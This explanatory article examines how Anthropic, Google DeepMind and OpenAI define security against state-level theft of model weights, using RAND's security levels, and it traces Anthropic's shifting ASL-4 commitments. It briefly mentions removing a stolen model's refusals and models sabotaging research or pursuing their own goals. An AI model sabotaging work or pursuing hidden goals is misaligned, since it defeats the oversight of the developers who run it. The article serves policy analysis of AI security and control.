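# Why frontier AI companies left their standards against state-level attackers undefined or conditional

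## What counts as a state-level attacker, and how do company policies grade security?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which make Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, each publish a policy listing the dangerous abilities they watch for in their models and the protection they intend to have in place once a model shows them. Part of that protection is against theft, because a company loses control of a model once someone else has copied it. The policies are fairly specific about keeping out criminals but much vaguer about the hackers and spies of foreign governments. The companies have left the standard for protecting against these state attackers unspecified, recommended it to the industry in general, or promised it only if their competitors do the same.

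### What a thief would take

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and their final values encode what the model can do. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost. According to the report, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

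Customers normally use a model by sending requests to the company's servers, without access to the weights. The company screens requests and answers with filters, has staff look for patterns of misuse, and can close accounts. None of these safeguards apply to a stolen copy on someone else's machines, and the company cannot see what the thief does with it. Training also teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training, but a person who holds the weights can remove the refusals by training the model further. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, says misuse is also harder to monitor when developers publish weights on purpose than when people can reach a model only through a company's interface. A company also cannot undo a theft. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time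 leaked irreversibly.

RAND's scale and the companies' security tiers both concentrate on weights, but the techniques behind AI progress are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers these techniques, which are scattered over code, messages and researchers' memories and can leak in a conversation. Weights are easier to protect because they are bulky and a company can keep them in a few guarded places.

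### How a scaling policy works

A scaling policy is a developer's published framework that requires specific safety and security measures if a model reaches a given level of capability, called a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

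Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels for the same purpose. To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need for each. The framework divides mitigations into deployment mitigations, which counter misuse of the company's own service, and security mitigations, which keep people from stealing or altering the weights. OpenAI's scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had two thresholds, High and Critical, since April 2025.

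In its strict form, the scheme commits a company to stop if its safeguards are inadequate. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Such a commitment is only as good as its description of those measures. For security, the description has to include an attacker, because measures that stop a lone hacker may not stop an intelligence service. RAND observed in 2024 that the scaling policies of the time had not yet defined concrete plans for security, and it offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint.

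### Five attackers and five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and with their help sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to stop attacks in that class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint RAND's definitions of the attack classes unchanged.

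| Class | Who might mount it | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
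| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100, from several professions | 1 year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders fit the table badly because someone like a disgruntled researcher lacks a team and a million-dollar budget but already has access. RAND puts such people in OC3 because robust defence against them takes about as much investment as defence against a criminal group, though some of the measures differ.

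RAND's budgets for state attackers also understate the attackers' resources, because they count only spending on the specific operation. Ten million dollars among 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, roughly a salary and little else. But an OC4 team starts with vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications, and an OC5 team starts with access that its government has built up over decades. RAND therefore warns against estimating a state's abilities from the price of an attack, since a state can reuse tools it has already developed at little extra cost.

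To decide what each security level should contain, the researchers listed 38 ways to access model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers assigned the defence against each method to the lowest security level whose attacker could feasibly use that method. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that moves from SL3 to SL4 therefore has to prepare for kinds of attack it could previously ignore.

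The lower levels are mostly good practice. SL1 includes multifactor authentication and a log of who has opened what. SL2 requires that weights be stored only on servers. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, a project that works towards the highest level, said in a talk, *Security*, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. At SL3, the company has to assume that the attacker may be an employee. Staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and two independent layers of security protect the weights from intruders.

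### Two meanings of "protection against states"

RAND's classes describe operations, and one country can mount operations of more than one class. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. That order of magnitude is plausible, because US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a *Washington Post* report that RAND cites. OC5 covers only the few highest-priority operations of the most capable states. These have to be rare because each can cost up to $1 billion, and the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for all its cyber operations in 2020.

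An intelligence service that tries to break into an AI company as part of its ordinary work is an OC4 attacker. If its government decides it must have the weights, the same service becomes an OC5 attacker, with ten times the people and a hundred times the money. SL4 security is meant to withstand OC4 attackers and SL5 to withstand OC5 attackers, so "protection against states" can mean either level. A company at SL4 could truthfully claim to withstand most state operations while remaining vulnerable to a rival government's highest-priority operation.

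RAND also offers less assurance for SL5 than for SL4. It describes SL4 as a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading institutions, but SL5, the highest level, only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority operations.

SL5 requires much more than SL4. At SL4, a company isolates the storage of its weights, limits in hardware how fast data can leave, and uses confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is working on it. It also has four independent layers of security, up from two at SL3. At SL5, it has eight layers and keeps its weights, except those in use for customers, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody has unsupervised access. Software and hardware come only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source, and security must match what the US government requires for its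 most closely held secrets. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* includes cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security in SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level.

Which of the two levels a dangerous model needs depends on how badly a state would want to steal it. The scaling policies give a reason to expect the worse case, because their thresholds mark the point at which a model can do something of great consequence. A capable government seems unlikely to treat the theft of a model that could automate AI research as routine. But a state can run only a few OC5 operations and has other uses for them, so SL4 would still stop most attempts and make the rest expensive. That is a real gain in security, though less than many readers would expect from a standard said to protect against a "state".

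Anthropic's current policy shows how easy it is to confuse the two meanings. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that stealing the model's weights would not help even teams "backed by top-tier states" to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Under RAND's definitions, SL4 supports that case only for a top-tier state's standard operations, not its top-priority ones. Anthropic also says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, which could require a higher level.

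A reference to the RAND scale is also less precise than it looks, because each level has both a definition (the attacker it should stop) and a benchmark (the measures that experts thought would stop that attacker). RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company that installed every item on the SL4 list would meet the benchmark, but some of RAND's own experts would still doubt that it met the definition.

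### Where the companies' tiers fall

The companies name their own tiers, and only some of them refer to RAND. Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Google DeepMind uses "Security Level 2+" for the misuse thresholds in version 3.1 of its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that update, describes this tier as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Those are OC3 attackers, so the tier goes beyond SL2 towards SL3.

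| Policy | Tier | Nearest RAND level | Whose placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | ASL-3 protections, in the company's own plan | SL3 | Inferred from its aim, non-state attackers |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Industry-wide recommendation for novel chemical or biological weapons and for automated research | SL4, "roughly" | Anthropic's own |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-4 | SL4 or SL5 | Inferred from its aim, state attackers |
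| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Security Level 2+, for misuse | Between SL2 and SL3 | SL2 as the base is Google DeepMind's own; the upper end is inferred |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical | None | No placement |

The inferred placements are rough. SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal groups, and a tier aimed at non-state attackers could leave some insiders out. ASL-4 cannot go in a single row of RAND's scale because "states" fits both of the top two. OpenAI's labels grade how dangerous a model is, not which attacker its weights should withstand. Google DeepMind makes separate security recommendations for misuse and for models that speed up AI research.

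### Undefined, recommended and conditional standards

The companies have put off a firm standard against states in three ways, which call for different questions.

An undefined standard is a tier that a policy names or promises without specifying its measures. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework set the Critical threshold but left the matching safeguards to be specified later. Outsiders cannot check whether a company meets such a standard, and the company's engineers cannot build towards it.

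A recommended standard is a tier that a company describes as right for the industry but does not commit to meeting itself, as Anthropic does with SL4 in version 3.4. Others can measure the company against that tier, but the company breaks no promise if it falls short.

A conditional standard is a commitment that takes effect only if a stated condition holds. Version 3.4 also contains one of these, because Anthropic commits to following its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This makes the SL4 standard both recommended and conditional. The value of such a commitment depends on how likely the condition is to be met and who decides whether it has been.

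## Did Anthropic define its state-level security standard when it said it would?

Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 security, its standard against state attackers, when it first put ASL-3, the tier below, into use in May 2025. By then it had published the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but had said little about the security itself beyond its aim. It is harder to say whether this broke a promise, because Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a broad promise to define ASL-4 and several narrower ones that left security out.

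### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous pathogens. Biosafety rule-makers can study the pathogens concerned, but in 2023 nobody had built a model that would need ASL-4. Anthropic thought that safety measures written so early would almost certainly not last. Version 1.0 of its policy, effective September 19, 2023, therefore defined only ASL-2, which covered the models of the time, and ASL-3. Anthropic committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

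This sentence doesn't specify which parts of ASL-4 Anthropic would define. In version 1.0, a level included the dangerous capabilities that qualify a model for it and the containment measures that keep the model's weights from being stolen or escaping. Anthropic also planned warning-sign evaluations, tests meant to go off before a model reaches the level. Other passages give separate timing for each of these.

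| Part of ASL-4 | What Anthropic promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A definition | Before training ASL-3 models |
| Warning-sign evaluations | A definition of the tests | Before training ASL-3 models |
| Containment measures, including security | A definition, and the measures in place | Before resuming training of a model found to be close to ASL-4 risk |

Anthropic explained that "before training ASL-3 models" meant before continuing to train a model that had triggered the ASL-3 evaluations. It designed those evaluations to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines raw computing power with improvements in training methods. The deadline for defining ASL-4 capabilities and tests would therefore come somewhat before a model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

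If a model triggered an evaluation and Anthropic concluded that it was close to the next level of risk, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and implemented its containment measures. Anthropic intended this procedure to apply, in principle, to all later levels. The deadline for ASL-4 security therefore depended on when a model came close to ASL-4, which might be long after the first ASL-3 model or quite soon after it.

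A reader of the broad sentence could fairly have expected Anthropic to list ASL-4's safety measures, including containment measures. Anthropic explained in a footnote that a level refers primarily to a specific set of safety measures, and only colloquially to the models that need them, so defining ASL-4 means listing its measures. The broad sentence also mentions ASL-4 alongside ASL-2 and ASL-3, whose definitions included containment measures.

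The more detailed passages favour a narrower reading. Anthropic's list of initial commitments, overview table and ASL-3 chapter each commit it to defining ASL-4 capabilities, evaluations or both, but none commits it to defining ASL-4 security by the same date. The procedure for triggered evaluations also covers a model approaching a level that Anthropic has yet to define, which could hardly happen if Anthropic had to finish defining each level before reaching the one below.

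The narrower reading fits the document as a whole better, though critics later quoted the broad sentence. An early reader in the online discussion *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", but thought this was probably acceptable.

### The security that Anthropic sketched

Anthropic included a guess at ASL-4 security in version 1.0 so that preparations could begin as early as possible. Theft would have to be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even with help from a significant number of employees and the model itself. Security would have to exceed that of the strongest technology companies.

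Anthropic's examples included SCIFs, the secure rooms where intelligence agencies handle secrets, and software protection suitable for Top Secret information. It also listed confidential computing and attack tests in which testers start with privileged internal accounts. External auditors would help verify the measures. Anthropic expected all this would probably take new security research and "multiple years of advance planning".

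The sketch combines elements of RAND's two highest security levels. Confidential computing comes from SL4, and protection fit for top government secrets comes from SL5. Anthropic's aim of making theft "prohibitively costly" does not show which level the company meant.

The sketch was not binding. Anthropic warned that its guesses about higher levels were speculative and would probably bear little resemblance to the final version, so it broke no promise by not building a SCIF. But if preparation took several years, as estimated, and Anthropic defined the measures only when a model was approaching ASL-4, it would have to either prepare for years based on a guess or stop training while it caught up. It did promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

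### How the wording changed from version 2.0 to version 2.2

In version 2.0, effective October 15, 2024, Anthropic began using ASL to refer only to groups of safeguards, with separate capability thresholds to determine when a model needed them.

In version 2.0, Anthropic also narrowed ASL-3's protection against states. In 2023, it had wanted ASL-3 security to ensure that states could not steal weights "without significant expense". Version 2.0 excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company and covered only those that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase the excluded groups' ability to do harm. That is a reasonable argument about a model whose main danger is helping amateurs, but the change left any defence against a state targeting Anthropic to a higher tier.

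Anthropic was still working out the capability thresholds for that tier. It promised to add them to the policy, and to test any model that passed the ASL-3 thresholds against them before deploying it. In 2023 the deadline had been a point in training. The change matters especially for security, because a thief can steal a model that the company has trained but not yet released.

Version 2.0 also contained the clearest promise about state-level security in any of these texts. Its single threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or to dramatically accelerate AI progress. At this threshold, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security and expected to require a higher standard that would protect against theft by states. It promised to specify the required safeguards in more detail when its models could do a wide range of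 software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, a checkpoint it could test for well before the threshold.

Version 2.1, effective March 31, 2025, finally attached ASL-4 to particular capabilities. Anthropic named two thresholds:

- **CBRN-4** (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) is the ability to substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes that already have expert teams. Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4 deployment and security standards, and planned to explain what those contained "in a future update".
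- **AI R&D-5** is the ability to dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. It required at least ASL-4 security, "which would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", and Anthropic thought that an even higher standard might be necessary.

These entries did not change in version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025. The thresholds were fairly exact. For example, Anthropic defined CBRN-4 as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

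Anthropic based the AI R&D-5 threshold on past progress. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after the main training run were worth another threefold. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold a year. A model would reach the threshold if Anthropic saw or projected two years of such progress in one, which is 35 squared, or roughly a thousandfold. The policy's only description of the security this capability required was the clause about state-level adversaries.

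Version 2.1 also weakened two parts of version 2.0. The expectation of state-level security had covered models that could automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic now made this capability a separate threshold, AI R&D-4, which required only ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic also dropped its promise to specify safeguards at the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. Once a model reached that checkpoint, the company would instead aim to have ASL-3 security roughly in place, report on its progress and begin testing for the full research thresholds.

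Anthropic assigned ASL-3 to one research threshold and ASL-4 to the other, but ASL-4 was still undefined. Anthropic could argue that these assignments specified the safeguards early, and the changelog does mention "additional detail" on safeguards.

Anthropic replaced the checkpoint with a promise to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. A description published the day before training would meet the final deadline. Anthropic would then still need years to put the measures in place, according to its 2023 guess, unless it had already been preparing without a published standard.

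Anthropic's policy did not allow it to proceed without an ASL-4 standard, even though it had left that standard undefined. Version 2.2 let Anthropic deploy or store a model if the model was well below the existing thresholds, or if ASL-3 safeguards were in place and the model was well below the next set of thresholds. A model at CBRN-4 meets neither condition, so on a strict reading Anthropic could not even have stored one until it amended the policy. But the detailed rules for a shortfall, such as temporary measures, deletion of weights and a halt to training, mention only ASL-3. In 2023, the equivalent procedure was meant for every level.

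By then, the policy also had another way out of its restrictions. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that its own models would not become acceptable just because other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk. It said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up AI towards disaster.

By version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic had written that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, in a way that posed a serious risk for the world. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. So ASL-4 was partly conditional even before Anthropic rewrote the policy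 in 2026.

### The lower tier and the insider exclusion

Anthropic did define a security standard for ASL-3. In version 2.0, the standard covered access controls, monitoring, supply chains and audits, and the company expected meeting it to occupy roughly 5–10% of employees. In May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2, which narrowed the set of attackers in scope, and later that month it activated ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4.

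Before version 2.2, the only insiders excluded from the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, even those with no link to a state. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Because this definition is based on access rather than skill, the exclusion covers the employees best placed to steal a model.

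Anthropic argued that the ASL-3 dangers did not justify protection against these people. The weapons threat it had in mind involved many users gaining access to an unguarded model, which seemed likelier to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's refusals on almost any topic) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. For models that automate research, its main worry was sabotage by the models themselves.

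This reasoning is sound for an amateur weapon-maker who cannot recruit an Anthropic engineer, but it is weaker if someone else steals the weights, because the thief could pass them on or publish them. Anthropic linked further work on insiders to its preparations for "higher security levels". In its 2023 sketch, Anthropic had expected ASL-4 to hold even against a significant number of employees, so the protection it removed from ASL-3 now depended on ASL-4, whose measures it had not published.

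### The charge of a broken promise

The dispute began the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had promised to define ASL-4 before releasing an ASL-3 model, and had now released one without doing so. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, repeated the charge online, accusing Anthropic of quietly dropping a commitment that had become inconvenient. He urged people not to work on AI capabilities there.

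Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, replied that the charge was false. He pointed to CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as clearly specified ASL-4 thresholds, and said that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 for both before release and found that it was not ASL-4. Samin then withdrew the charge and apologised. As he now recalled it, the original commitment was to define thresholds, not mitigations.

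The retraction does not settle whether Anthropic defined the standard when it said it would. Hubinger named the research threshold AI R&D-4, which required only ASL-3 security. AI R&D-5 was the one that required ASL-4 security. Samin's recollection was also incomplete, because the 2023 deadline had covered evaluations as well as capabilities. Other readers asked where Anthropic had defined the ASL-4 standard itself, and pointing to the thresholds did not answer that question.

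Anthropic largely kept its promise on capabilities. It published the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds in version 2.1 of its policy, less than two months before it released Claude Opus 4. But the 2023 deadline was a point in training, and some of the training it was meant to hold back may already have taken place. The new thresholds also left out some of the dangers Anthropic had guessed at in 2023. It had no threshold for cyberattacks, which it was still assessing, and it treated autonomous replication as one reason for its checkpoint. These omissions broke no promise, because Anthropic had labelled the 2023 list a guess.

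According to Hubinger, the system card that Anthropic published with Claude 4 details the warning-sign evaluations, so they existed by the time of release. Obsolete objected that Anthropic had committed in 2023 to define them before training, and that the current policy did not contain them.

Anthropic had already replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold in version 2.0. It explained in its changelog that predefined tests can miss new risks and that the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. As a result, outsiders don't learn which tests Anthropic relied on until it reports the results.

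In version 2.1 Anthropic withdrew the promise. It wrote in its changelog that it would no longer commit to defining the next level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the current one, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That explains why Anthropic stopped defining evaluations level by level, but not why it left the security standard undefined, since it had kept ASL-4 as a discrete level of security and required it for AI R&D-5 by name.

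Anthropic had not defined the ASL-4 security measures when it activated ASL-3. If "define ASL-4" had its ordinary meaning in version 1.0, Anthropic failed to deliver what it had promised. Under the narrower passages, the measures were not yet due, because Anthropic had ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4. The narrower reading is somewhat better supported, so calling this a plain breach goes too far. But if Anthropic wanted readers to expect only thresholds and tests, it should not have written that it would define the level.

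Anthropic might also argue that it had never strictly reached ASL-3, but this would help it only a little. It described its activation of ASL-3 as "precautionary and provisional" because it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold. A commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether the release had therefore not technically broken the commitment. However, the 2023 deadline for capabilities and tests depended on a model triggering the evaluations, which was meant to happen before the model became truly dangerous. And under version 2.2, when Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold, it must act as though the model has passed it.

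### Whether Anthropic announced the change

Anthropic's spokesperson gave Obsolete a different defence, that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company also rejected the suggestion that it could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable.

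Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy from the start, and nobody in the dispute showed that it had skipped a step in doing so. But the appeal to the October 2024 version is only partly right, because Anthropic still promised there to add the ASL-4 thresholds and to specify its safeguards for AI research at the checkpoint. According to its own changelog, Anthropic withdrew the older commitment in March 2025, shortly before the first model it would have applied to.

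Readers could easily have missed the withdrawal. On its web page listing the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.1 as a set of "minor updates" and mentions the new commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds, but not the one it replaced. Anthropic does disclose the removal and the reason for it in the changelog inside the policy document. Obsolete updated its article after publication to make clear that a linked document discussed the change. Anthropic does not mention on the web page or in the changelog that it also dropped its promise to specify safeguards at the checkpoint, which bore more directly on security against states than anything in the 2023 text.

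The delay reflects a real difficulty. The forum post *The current state of RSPs* observes that it is hard to determine in advance which safety practices are necessary and sufficient to avert a risk, even when people agree on which capabilities are dangerous. Anthropic could still have published a provisional standard and revised it, as it did with ASL-3. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi later criticised the company for not being proactive enough about ASL-4 and for changing requirements "somewhat when inconvenient". The dates fit that criticism but do not prove the motive, since the update that withdrew the commitment also supplied the thresholds Anthropic had owed since 2023.

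While this version of the scheme was in force, Anthropic did not publish the update that was to explain ASL-4. It lists no version between 2.2 and 3.0, which rewrote the whole policy and took effect on February 24, 2026. Two weeks earlier, the company had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, one step below the research threshold that required ASL-4 security, but that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming harder.

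## Why did Anthropic turn that standard into a recommendation for the whole industry in 2026?

Anthropic says it could not promise to meet the standard alone. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped the ASL-4 requirement and instead recommended that all leading developers reach roughly RAND's SL4 once their models become dangerous enough. SL4 is a public benchmark, whereas ASL-4 was still undefined when Anthropic dropped it. But Anthropic no longer has to meet the standard itself, except in a few situations that depend on its competitors.

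### Two sets of measures for each threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective February 24, has a three-column table at its centre. The first column lists four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, models with the opportunity to sabotage important work, and models that can automate research and development (R&D). The second lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do. The third lists "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic believes would keep catastrophic risk low if the whole industry followed them.

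Most of the recommendations describe what a developer should be able to show. At the weapons thresholds, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic names measures that such an argument would probably need, including levels of security, but does not fix them in advance. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would like third parties to judge. For now, Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate.

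The rewrite also introduced two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that Anthropic has set itself but says are not hard commitments. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and the protections in place, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify continuing.

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the following five months. Version 3.1 (April 2) changed the definition of automated R&D, version 3.2 (April 29) allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, version 3.3 (May 26) redefined the novel weapons threshold, and version 3.4 (July 8) changed the definition of automated R&D again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which appears to be the latest version, repeats version 3.0's two passages on SL4 word for word. The revisions therefore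 changed when the recommendation applies but not the level of security recommended.

### The two thresholds that call for SL4

| Threshold | Security in version 2.2, at the nearest threshold | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.4 | Recommendation to the industry in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | ASL-4 expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Roughly SL4, depending on the attackers |
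| Automated R&D | At least ASL-4, to stop theft by states | "Moonshot" security research, close monitoring of AI development, and other safety work | Roughly SL4, depending on the attackers, plus protection against the most privileged insiders |

In version 3.0, the novel weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The weapons had to be capable of far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The revised wording requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would let this team take a weapon from design to use without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, as it would otherwise have to.

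The revision lowered the required damage, so a weapon comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, but it raised the ability a model must have. A model that greatly helped an expert team but could not replace a specialist the team lacked might have met the old definition and would not meet the new one. Anthropic said it wanted the definition to more closely track the threat it is concerned about.

If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to the most likely routes to such weapons. It will also identify the most worrying of these routes and share ideas for early detection with policymakers. The phrase "at least as strong as" ASL-3 allows Anthropic to strengthen the security of the model's weights, but none of these commitments requires it to. The threshold concerns well-resourced groups, but the security Anthropic guarantees is mainly against weaker ones.

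The automated R&D threshold has been harder to define. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept the measure it had used for AI R&D-5, the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternatives. The threshold would be met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress ran at twice the rate expected without significant AI help and automation was a plausible cause.

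In version 3.4, Anthropic made the second alternative harder to satisfy. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Suppose AI researchers kept progress at its former pace when it would otherwise have slowed by half. This could have counted under version 3.1, because progress was twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but it does not count under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each advance speeds up the next.

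That definition is reasonable for its purpose, but less suitable for deciding how well to guard the weights. The models in the example would still double the speed of research for whoever ran them, so they would be well worth stealing. Anthropic does say it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding measures.

At this threshold, Anthropic recommends protection against malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and against teams backed by top-tier states. Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for threats, test its models for dangerous tendencies, improve its search for jailbreaks, and publish Risk Reports with outside review. The plan does not specify which attackers the weights must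 withstand, or commit Anthropic to having stronger security in place when the model exists.

The choice of SL4 may have made the standard weaker as well as voluntary. Version 2.2 required ASL-4 at the equivalent threshold, and ASL-4 could have covered a state's top-priority operations too.

### Which attackers count

The recommended security depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime", so members of such a regime would not have to protect their weights from one another. Anthropic attaches a similar condition to the novel weapons threshold.

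The condition makes sense if the main danger of theft is that the thief will run the model without safeguards. A thief bound by the same enforced rules would have to apply those safeguards, so the theft would do less harm. Developers could then spend less on defending themselves against each other and concentrate on attackers the rules don't cover.

The same rule can raise or lower the requirement. If a leading cyber power stays outside the regime and badly wants the weights, companies would have to defend against its top-priority operations, which means SL5 on RAND's scale. If all the leading powers join, the remaining attackers might be criminal groups and less capable states, and something below SL4 could be enough. Anthropic does not say who would decide whether a regime is credible, or how it would treat a state that joins and still steals weights. Governments already spy on states they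 have agreements with, so membership alone would be weak evidence that a state is no threat.

### When the recommendations would bind Anthropic

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic describes three situations in which it would do more than its own plan requires:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
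- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and again delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better measure.** If Anthropic could adopt the measure at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay anything.

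A model is "highly capable" here if it has crossed the automated R&D threshold. A model that can replace a leading weapons specialist but cannot automate research triggers neither commitment to delay. For novel weapons, therefore, almost the only commitment supporting the SL4 recommendation is the promise to adopt a competitor's better measures when they are affordable.

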